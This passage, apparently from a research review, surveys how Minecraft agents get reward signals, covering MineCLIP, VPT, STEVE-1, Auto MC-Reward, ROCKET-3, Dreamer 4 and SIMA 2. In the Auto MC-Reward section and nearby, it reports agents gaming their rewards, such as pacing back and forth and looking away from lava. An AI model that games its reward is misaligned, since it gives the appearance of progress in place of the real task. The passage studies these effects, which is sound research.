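DECKARD also divides crafting into subgoals, but it checks the recipes by trying them. Nottingham and colleagues prompted Codex, an OpenAI language model for writing code, to list the ingredients and required tools for 391 Minecraft items. Codex listed the right ingredients for 66% of the items and also got the quantities right for 55%. Among the 37 items needed for tools, the figures were 81% and 69%.

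DECKARD treats the list as a set of guesses and alternates between two phases:

1. In the "Dream" phase, it picks an item it has never obtained whose listed ingredients it already knows how to get. If it has a goal, such as a stone pickaxe, it only considers items on the predicted path to that goal.
2. In the "Wake" phase, it collects the ingredients with the policies it has learned so far and then explores until it gets the new item or runs out of time. If it succeeds, it records how it got the item, which corrects the list where Codex was wrong.

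For example, Codex wrongly listed glass as something to pick up without tools. DECKARD still learned how to make it and corrected the entry.

DECKARD trains a separate policy for each material the agent has to collect, such as logs or cobblestone. Each policy starts from VPT, the agent that OpenAI trained on Minecraft videos, so it can already move around and gather things. Training changes only a small set of added weights, about 2% of the size of the whole network. The agent begins each training episode with the items it needs, such as a wooden pickaxe for mining cobblestone. DECKARD doesn't need policies for crafted items because it makes them with MineDojo's single crafting action.

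MineCLIP provides a reward within each of these subgoals. Nottingham and colleagues average its score over the last 50 steps, written $\bar s_t$, and compute

$$r_t = 0.005 \cdot \max(\bar s_t - 21,\ 0)$$

The agent receives this amount only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. It gets 1 point when the target item enters its inventory.

Unlike DIRECT, this formula uses no negative prompts. It compares the score with a fixed threshold of 21, which would be a cosine of 0.21 if the score is the cosine times 100. A single threshold can't suit every goal equally well, because some sentences score higher than others on almost any Minecraft picture.

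The rule about new maxima limits how much the agent can earn by looking. Suppose the score has been 21 for a while, then jumps to 27 when a tree comes into view and stays there. The 50-step average then rises by 0.12 per step for 50 steps. If the rule applies to this average, the agent earns 0.0006 points at the first step, 0.0012 at the second, and so on up to 0.03 at the fiftieth. These add up to about 0.77, less than the 1 point for getting the log, and the agent earns nothing more by looking at the tree unless the score rises further.

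### What DECKARD's results show about the reward

Nottingham and colleagues compared DECKARD with an agent that had the same pretrained network and the same kind of MineCLIP reward but no subgoals. This agent trained directly on the final item for up to 6 million steps. For logs and sand, which are single subgoals, it is equivalent to one of DECKARD's policies. It failed completely on items further up the chain, while DECKARD learned to make stone pickaxes, furnaces and glass.

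This is a cleaner comparison than the one with MineAgent, because both agents used MineCLIP's reward and started from a network that could already collect wood. It suggests that the reward isn't enough by itself to get an agent through a crafting chain, even when the agent already knows the basic movements. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the other benefits of subgoals. DECKARD's policies also trained with the right tools in hand and received a bonus for each material instead of one bonus at the end.

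Codex's recipes mainly saved time. DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps with them and in 32 million without them. Without the recipes, it trained policies for about fifteen materials, most of which it did not need. The final success rates were the same, so an agent can discover the crafting order from experience if it records which items led to which. DECKARD learned faster with recipes than without them even when the recipes had wrong ingredients added or right ones removed.

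Nottingham and colleagues did not train a version without MineCLIP's reward, so its contribution is unknown. VPT can already find and break logs, and the 1-point bonus alone may have been enough to improve on that. Training each subgoal with only the bonus would test this. A second run that replaced MineCLIP's score with a random one would show whether the extra reward needs to be related to the goal.

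### Giving the reward one written step at a time

Fan and colleagues suggested, but did not test, another way to handle long tasks. Some MineDojo tasks come with instructions written by GPT-3. MineCLIP could receive these instructions one step at a time, instead of one sentence for the whole task, so that the reward changes as the agent progresses.

This would solve part of the problem. The sentence would be about trees when the agent is at a tree and about stone when it is at a rock face, and MineCLIP recognises such visible, nearby things well. MineAgent's policy already takes a sentence as input, so it could be given the current step and would not have to keep track of its progress.

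The instructions would need to be better, though. For "find material and craft a gold pickaxe", GPT-3 wrote nine steps in which the agent finds trees and gathers wood, does the same for stone, iron and gold, and then crafts the pickaxe. The list leaves out the crafting table, the sticks and all three pickaxes the agent needs along the way. In the list, the agent also gathers iron ingots from the ground, although a player has to smelt them from ore in a furnace. An agent that followed the list exactly would get stuck at the fourth step because it would have no pickaxe to mine the stone.

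The program also has to decide when a step is finished, so that it can move on to the next sentence. It could use MineCLIP's score. That score worked well for judging the four simple creative tasks, but only when averaged over an entire episode, whereas the program would have to check at every time step while the agent is still playing. If 1% of checks wrongly mark a step as finished and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 200 checks is 87%. The real figure would be lower, since neighbouring checks share most of their frames, but one false alarm is enough to send the agent to the stone without any wood. The picture also doesn't show whether the agent has gathered two logs or three.

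The inventory is a much better test of success for steps that produce an item. Plan4MC and DECKARD both use it to choose the next skill. Someone, or a language model, must first translate each step into an item and a quantity, such as "gather the wood" into "three logs". The program then has a coded success test for every step, and MineCLIP is needed only to guide the agent between them.

Changing the sentence can also give the agent a reason not to finish a stage. Suppose it earns 0.45 per time step with DIRECT while it stands at a tree, and the sentence changes to "find a place with a lot of stone" as soon as it has enough wood. With no stone in sight, its reward drops to zero, whereas staying at the tree could have earned it a discounted total of up to 45. Each finished stage therefore needs a bonus large enough to outweigh what the agent gives up. With DELTA, the match probability may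 be much lower for the new sentence than for the old one, so the agent would be penalized for making progress unless the program skipped the reward for that time step.

Some long goals have visibly different stages. For "sail on boat with a sheep", GPT-3's instructions are to find a boat, put the sheep in it, climb in and steer. A boat, a sheep in a boat and a view across the water look different. None of these stages adds an item to the inventory, so MineCLIP's score would be a more useful test of progress for this goal than for making a pickaxe.

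## What later Minecraft agents use instead

Minecraft agents today don't have to rely on a score like MineCLIP's. They can learn from recordings of human play, reward code that a language model writes, success checks inside the game, practice in a learned model of the game, or a general vision-language model that grades videos. Some of these options need recordings that include the player's key presses, some need the game's internal state, and some need hundreds of processors.

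Most of the later agents also learned to play by imitation before training with any reward, whereas MineAgent started from a random policy. Part of their advantage over MineAgent therefore comes from a better starting policy rather than a better reward.

### Filling in the missing key presses

MineCLIP learns from YouTube videos without knowing which keys the player pressed. The team behind *Video PreTraining (VPT)* worked out the missing actions, in four steps:

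1. They paid people to play Minecraft, recorded about 2,000 hours of video with every key press and mouse movement, and trained an inverse dynamics model on it. This model watches a stretch of video and estimates the player's action at each frame.
2. They collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and kept the 70,000 hours that showed ordinary survival play without webcam pictures or channel logos.
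3. They ran the inverse dynamics model on these videos to label every frame with an action.
4. They trained a policy to predict the labelled action from the frames up to that point.

The inverse dynamics model's task is easier than the policy's because its input also includes what happens next. If the view swings right, the player moved the mouse right, and if a menu opens, the player pressed the key for it. A policy has to choose an action before the result is visible, when several actions may be reasonable. The inverse dynamics model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy on recordings it had not trained on. In a smaller experiment, using more than 100 hours of recorded actions brought little or no improvement.

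The policy takes much more compute to train than MineCLIP. It has half a billion parameters, and training it took about nine days on 720 V100 GPUs, while Fan and colleagues used eight V100s for MineCLIP. But OpenAI released the policy's weights and the paid players' recordings, so later researchers can start from them.

By imitation alone, the agent learned to break logs and make planks. It made a crafting table about once in five hours of play, while the paid players made more than five an hour. The team then fine-tuned it on videos of the early game and trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. This took 1.3 million episodes of ten minutes each, or almost 25 years of play. The table shows how often the agent and human players with the same goal got the main items:

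| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The same reinforcement learning earned almost no reward when it started from a randomly initialised network. Imitation made early successes frequent enough for the agent to learn from the item rewards. The team also penalised the agent for moving too far from the policy it had learned by imitation. Without this penalty, the agent never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it forgot how to do the later steps before earning a reward for them.

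VPT's best result still depends on rewards that a program reads from the game. Its policy also takes no instructions, so it plays roughly as a typical player would. Giving it the videos' captions as an extra input made it only weakly steerable.

### MineCLIP as a description of the goal

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, made VPT follow instructions by giving it MineCLIP vectors as goals. They needed recordings with actions but no reward. They took about a month of play, partly from OpenAI's paid players and partly from VPT agents, and turned it into training examples as follows:

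1. Pick a random moment in a recording.
2. Encode the 16 frames that end at that moment with MineCLIP. The resulting vector describes what the player has just achieved.
3. Attach this vector, as the goal, to all the steps that led up to the moment.
4. Pick another moment further on and repeat.

They then trained VPT to predict the recorded action from the frames so far and the goal vector. Labelling past play with its actual outcome as the goal is called hindsight relabelling.

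Suppose a player walks up to a tree and breaks a log, and the chosen moment comes right after the log breaks. Every step of the walk now has a goal vector for a close-up of a broken trunk. From the recorded actions, the policy learns that players walk towards the tree before such a picture appears, so the match between clip and goal doesn't have to rise during the walk. MineCLIP only has to give different vectors to different results, so its weakness at measuring distance does much less harm here than in a reward.

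A written instruction needs one more step, because its vector lies some way from the vectors of clips that show it. Even when "chop a tree" matches a clip well, the cosine between their vectors is far below 1. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore trained a small network to turn a sentence vector into a plausible clip vector. They wrote 2,000 instructions for short clips by hand, had a language model write 8,000 more, and used MineCLIP to find further matching clips in their recordings.

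The agent still tended to ignore its goal and play as VPT would. To correct this, the program runs the policy twice at every step, once with the goal and once without, and exaggerates the difference. Write $\ell$ for the policy's scores for the actions before the softmax:

$$\ell = (1+\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{goal}} - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{no goal}}$$

Suppose "attack" and "forward" both score 1.0 when the agent is given the goal, but "attack" scores 0.5 and "forward" scores 1.2 when it isn't. With λ = 0, the two actions are equally likely. With λ = 5, the combined scores are 3.5 for "attack" and 0 for "forward", so the agent attacks 97% of the time. In practice, Lifshitz and colleagues found that values between 5 and 7 worked best and that the agent then collected 15 times as much wood as with λ = 0.

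With a suitable instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did without instructions. These figures come from the game's item counts, so they don't depend on MineCLIP's scoring. On other tasks, Lifshitz and colleagues measured success by the distance between the agent's video and the goal in MineCLIP's embedding space. This is weaker evidence because MineCLIP also supplied the goal. By their count, the agent reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks.

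Training cost only $60 in computing time because VPT and MineCLIP already existed. But the wording of the instruction matters a lot. "Get dirt" yielded 9 blocks on average, while a longer prompt that repeated the request in several ways yielded 27.

STEVE-1 handles short tasks much better than long ones. When its only goal was a clip of a player building a tower or making planks, it almost never succeeded. When Lifshitz and colleagues first gave it a clip of collecting dirt and then one of building a tower, it succeeded in half the attempts. With collecting wood as the first goal and making planks as the second, it succeeded in 70% of attempts. Someone still had to choose the goals and how long each should last.

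Other agents also use MineCLIP as a component. Plan4MC's skills use its image encoder, and COPL uses MineCLIP to locate animals. Neither use requires a score that rises steadily as the agent makes progress.

### Reward code from a language model

Instead of writing dense rewards by hand, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, gave the work to GPT-4. Their program gives GPT-4 a description of the task and a list of variables it can use, including the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, the agent's health and its past positions. GPT-4 then writes two Python functions. One is for success and serious failures such as death, and the other is for progress along the way. Only the signs of their outputs count:

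$$R = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{sparse}) + 0.1\,\operatorname{sgn}(\text{dense})$$

GPT-4 therefore doesn't have to choose the size of each reward. Given a second prompt, it reviews the code for errors, up to three times. After the agent has trained on the reward, a third prompt gives GPT-4 the last 32 steps of ten failed episodes, and it identifies what went wrong and revises the code.

The revisions for a diamond search show why this last stage is needed. The agent started deep underground with an iron pickaxe. The first version of the code rewarded movement, so the agent walked back and forth. GPT-4 changed the code to reward visiting new places. The agent then kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view, and the agent learned to look up or down to keep it off the screen. A limit on how far the agent could tilt its view finally led it to turn aside and continue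 the search.

These loopholes resemble those in MineCLIP's reward. A progress reward of 0.1 at every step can add up to 10 at a discount factor of 0.99, which Li and colleagues also used, while success earns only 1. An agent that can collect the progress reward indefinitely has little reason to finish. But a person can read the code and find the line responsible, which isn't possible with MineCLIP's 150 million parameters.

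Li and colleagues also trained agents with a MineCLIP reward on the same three tasks. The agents had to find diamond ore, get within one block of a tree on open plains, or get within two blocks of a cow. All the agents had first learned to play by imitation. These are the success rates in percent:

| Training | Find diamond ore | Approach a tree | Approach a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9 | 2.5 | 22.4 |
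| Reward for success only | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| MineCLIP reward | 40.5 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4's reward code | 45.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 |

GPT-4's code did best on all three tasks, but MineCLIP came second each time, ahead of two general methods for encouraging exploration that the table leaves out. The tree result is especially good for MineCLIP because agents trained on its reward walked up to a tree in two thirds of the episodes, whereas in other experiments they had tended to watch a target from a distance. Their imitation training may explain the difference, since an agent that already tends to walk forward will often reach a tree if the reward just teaches it to keep the tree in view. Approaching a cow is also easier than hunting one.

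Underground, the MineCLIP reward hardly improved on imitation. Li and colleagues attribute this to tunnels looking much the same wherever the agent goes. They also say that computing the score at every step made training unacceptably slow. The comparison is limited because training lasted only 256,000 steps and the published table doesn't show variation between runs.

GPT-4's first attempt at the diamond reward was worse than MineCLIP's reward. Agents trained on GPT-4's code before it was reviewed or revised found ore in 35.1% of episodes, compared with 38.9% for imitation alone. Reviewing the code raised this to 40.5%, and analyzing failed episodes raised it to 45.2%. A language model that writes reward code once, without seeing what the agent does with it, may therefore make the agent perform worse than imitation alone.

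Li and colleagues then used such rewards to improve four steps of the full route to a diamond. Starting in a forest, the agent got a diamond in 36.5% of episodes, up from 28.8% with imitation alone. On the plains, where wood is scarce, success rose from 0% to 28.1%. The trained agent needs only the picture and its position, but the reward code needs the game's internal state throughout training. The code can reward only what that state describes, so it suits "approach a tree" much better than "build a haunted house with zombie inside".

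A language model can also write the agent's behaviour directly. Voyager (2023), which shares authors with MineDojo, writes its skills as programs and checks whether they work. Such an agent doesn't need a reward to train a policy, but its programs need commands to call.

### Success checks on 100,000 tasks

MineAgent learned very little on most tasks when its only reward came from success checks. Shaofei Cai, who led the 2023 tests of MineAgent, later tried such checks with a much stronger agent. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and a program that generates about 100,000 tasks.

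The agent, called ROCKET-3 in the team's code, gets its goal as a picture instead of a sentence. To make a task, the program goes through these steps:

1. Choose a random place in a random world and put some blocks or animals there.
2. Move the player to a nearby viewpoint and save a picture in which one of the objects is visible.
3. Outline that object in the picture with SAM 2, a general model for separating objects from their background.
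4. Move the agent to a starting point, which in the hardest tasks is about 60 blocks away.
5. Tell the agent what to do to the object, for example break it or shoot it, and read from the simulator whether it succeeded.

An agent given a goal picture may recognise a hill or a tree from it and work out where to go, even if it can't see the target at first. A text instruction such as "hunt a sheep" describes no landmarks that could guide the agent when no sheep is in view.

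ROCKET-3 starts from ROCKET-2, an earlier agent trained by imitation. ROCKET-2 succeeded in 7% of attempts at the new tasks, which earned enough rewards for PPO to learn from. Training raised the average success rate to 28%. Archery improved most, from less than 1% to 28%. As with VPT, a penalty for straying from the original policy was essential for stable training, and agents without imitation training failed.

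Cai and colleagues trained STEVE-1 with the same reinforcement learning, but its success rate stayed close to zero. They conclude that language is a poor way to describe distant or hidden targets. This explanation is plausible, but STEVE-1 and ROCKET-2 also had different networks and imitation training. STEVE-1 may have succeeded too rarely at the start to learn from a success check, regardless of how its goals were expressed. Giving ROCKET-2 sentences instead of pictures would test the explanation better.

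The system also trained on far more frames than the agents in the tests of MineCLIP. It collected about 500 frames a second for about three days per experiment, or roughly 130 million frames, while Jiang and colleagues had stopped after a million. Its hardware was more modest than VPT's, with eight A800 GPUs for training and six smaller ones for running the game.

This method doesn't use MineCLIP. The reward comes from the simulator, and the agent processes what it sees with an image encoder trained on ordinary pictures. However, each task is a single interaction with a visible type of object, and someone has to provide a picture of the target for every new goal. This rules out goals like building a house, because a house that doesn't exist yet can't be outlined in a picture.

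### Practising inside a learned model of the game

An agent can also learn without playing the game at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained their agent, Dreamer 4, entirely on the recordings that OpenAI had collected for VPT. These contain 2,541 hours of video with the players' actions and a log of game events. Training has three phases:

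1. A network learns to predict the next frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. This is the world model.
2. The network also learns to predict which action the player takes and when a reward arrives.
3. The world model generates imagined play, the network estimates the rewards in it, and reinforcement learning improves the policy.

Dreamer 4 learns its reward from labels based on the event log. Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item, and marked the exact moments when the log recorded a success. Imagined play has no event log, so the network has to detect success in what it has generated. MineCLIP's reward was also learned, but from transcripts that only loosely matched the video.

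An earlier version of Dreamer 4, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, practised in the real game as well as in imagination. All of its agents found a diamond within 100 million steps of play, without human recordings. Dreamer 4 trained without any trial and error in the game. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it got a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is based on about seven successes, so the true rate could well be half or twice that.

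The closest competitor was an agent that Hafner and colleagues built by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, on the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Practice in imagination also made Dreamer 4 better than it had been after the second phase, most of all at getting the hardest items. VPT got diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, a much higher rate than Dreamer 4's, but only after more than a million episodes in the real game.

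As in Plan4MC, the agent doesn't discover the crafting order itself. During the tests, a fixed sequence of task prompts guides it towards the diamond. Training used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips, so few university groups could repeat it.

The world model can be trained with far fewer action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all the video but with actions for only 100 hours, and these achieved at least 85% of the accuracy gain that a full set of actions provides. Web videos could therefore supply most of the training material, though the team hasn't yet trained on them. These videos have no event log, so their rewards would need another source. MineCLIP or a similar model might be able to label them for goals such as digging a hole, but it would have to identify the moment of success, which it isn't trained to do.

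LS-Imagine, the agent that zooms in on distant targets, combines a world model with MineCLIP, but it also has to practise in the real game.

### A general vision-language model as the judge

A large vision-language model can grade an agent's video against any instruction, much as the automatic judges in recent benchmarks do. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, uses Gemini models this way. Its agent is a small Gemini model that the team fine-tuned on recordings of human play in several 3D games, including the players' key presses and mouse movements. The agent sees only the screen and uses the keyboard and mouse.

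SIMA 2 wasn't trained on Minecraft, so its team used MineDojo to test how well it plays an unfamiliar game. They chose 50 programmatic tasks from the combat, harvest and tech tree categories, each with 15 different starting configurations, and judged success from the game's state. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 tasks, including harvesting coal and logs and fighting spiders and zombies, while its predecessor completed two. Experienced gamers who had never played Minecraft succeeded in about 19% of their first attempts at 16 of the tasks. That figure is a share of attempts rather than tasks, so it can't be compared directly with SIMA 2's 26 out of 50.

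This test shows how well skills from other games carry over to Minecraft. It doesn't show what Gemini's grades can teach an agent there, because the reinforcement learning before the test used coded success checks and no Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team tried the grades in a different game, ASKA, in which players build a Viking village. In each round of training:

1. One Gemini model proposes a task that looks possible in the current situation, or the team supplies a fixed list.
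2. The agent attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The criteria include whether the agent finished the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions.
4. The agent trains on its own scored attempts.

The team adjusted the grading prompt until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of videos. The agent's scores rose from round to round and eventually passed 50 on every task in the fixed list. This is encouraging, but those scores come from the same kind of judge that selected what the agent learned from. MineCLIP's scores on creative tasks have the same weakness.

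Gemini's grades also cover the whole attempt, so they can take account of something that happened a minute earlier, which MineCLIP's 16 frames can't capture. But Gemini gives only one score per attempt, so the agent gets no guidance along the way. That works for an agent that already succeeds now and then, but it would have been of little use to MineAgent.

General knowledge of Minecraft doesn't replace practice. The SIMA Team tested Gemini models on the training games without first training them on game actions. Even the larger model succeeded in only 7% of tasks.

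### Which signal for which goal

The table lists what each option needs. The last column is about goals that nobody has written a success test for, such as "build a haunted house".

| Source of the signal | Recorded actions | Access to game state | Computing | Goals without a coded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP reward | None | Only for the success bonus | A 150-million-parameter model at every step | Yes, if short and visible |
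| Imitation from video (VPT) | 100 to 2,000 hours | None for imitation, item counts for the later rewards | 720 GPUs for nine days, or the released weights | No, it takes no goals |
| Imitation with MineCLIP goals (STEVE-1) | About a month of play | None | $60, on top of VPT and MineCLIP | Yes, if short |
| Reward code from GPT-4 (Auto MC-Reward) | 153 hours, for the imitation stage | Throughout training | A few GPT-4 calls per training run | Only if the variables describe progress |
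| Success checks at scale (ROCKET-3) | Yes, for the imitation stage | Throughout training | 14 GPUs for three days | No |
| World model (Dreamer 4) | 2,541 hours, possibly far fewer | A log of events in the recordings | 256 to 1,024 TPU chips | No, in its published form |
| Vision-language model as judge (SIMA 2) | Yes, from many games | None for the grades | A large model for each attempt | Yes |

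For a crafting chain, the inventory gives a better signal than any video score, and all the agents above that obtained a diamond relied on item counts, event logs or success checks at some point. For a short task with a visible result, STEVE-1 is the easiest agent to try first, since its weights are public and it may already be able to do the task.

A contrastive video-text reward such as MineCLIP's is still reasonable when no code checks whether the agent succeeded, the result is visible within a second or so of video, and the agent succeeds too rarely to learn from a single reward per attempt. The reward works better if the target stays still or comes to the agent. Finding an unusual landscape is one suitable task. Researchers still use MineCLIP for visual goals, as in *VLM-AR3L* (2026).

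Anyone who chooses this option should start from a policy that can already walk and use tools, such as VPT. The results for trees suggest that MineCLIP's reward works much better with such a start, although no experiment has yet compared the same reward with and without it. CLIP4MC is the better choice if the agent has to chase something.
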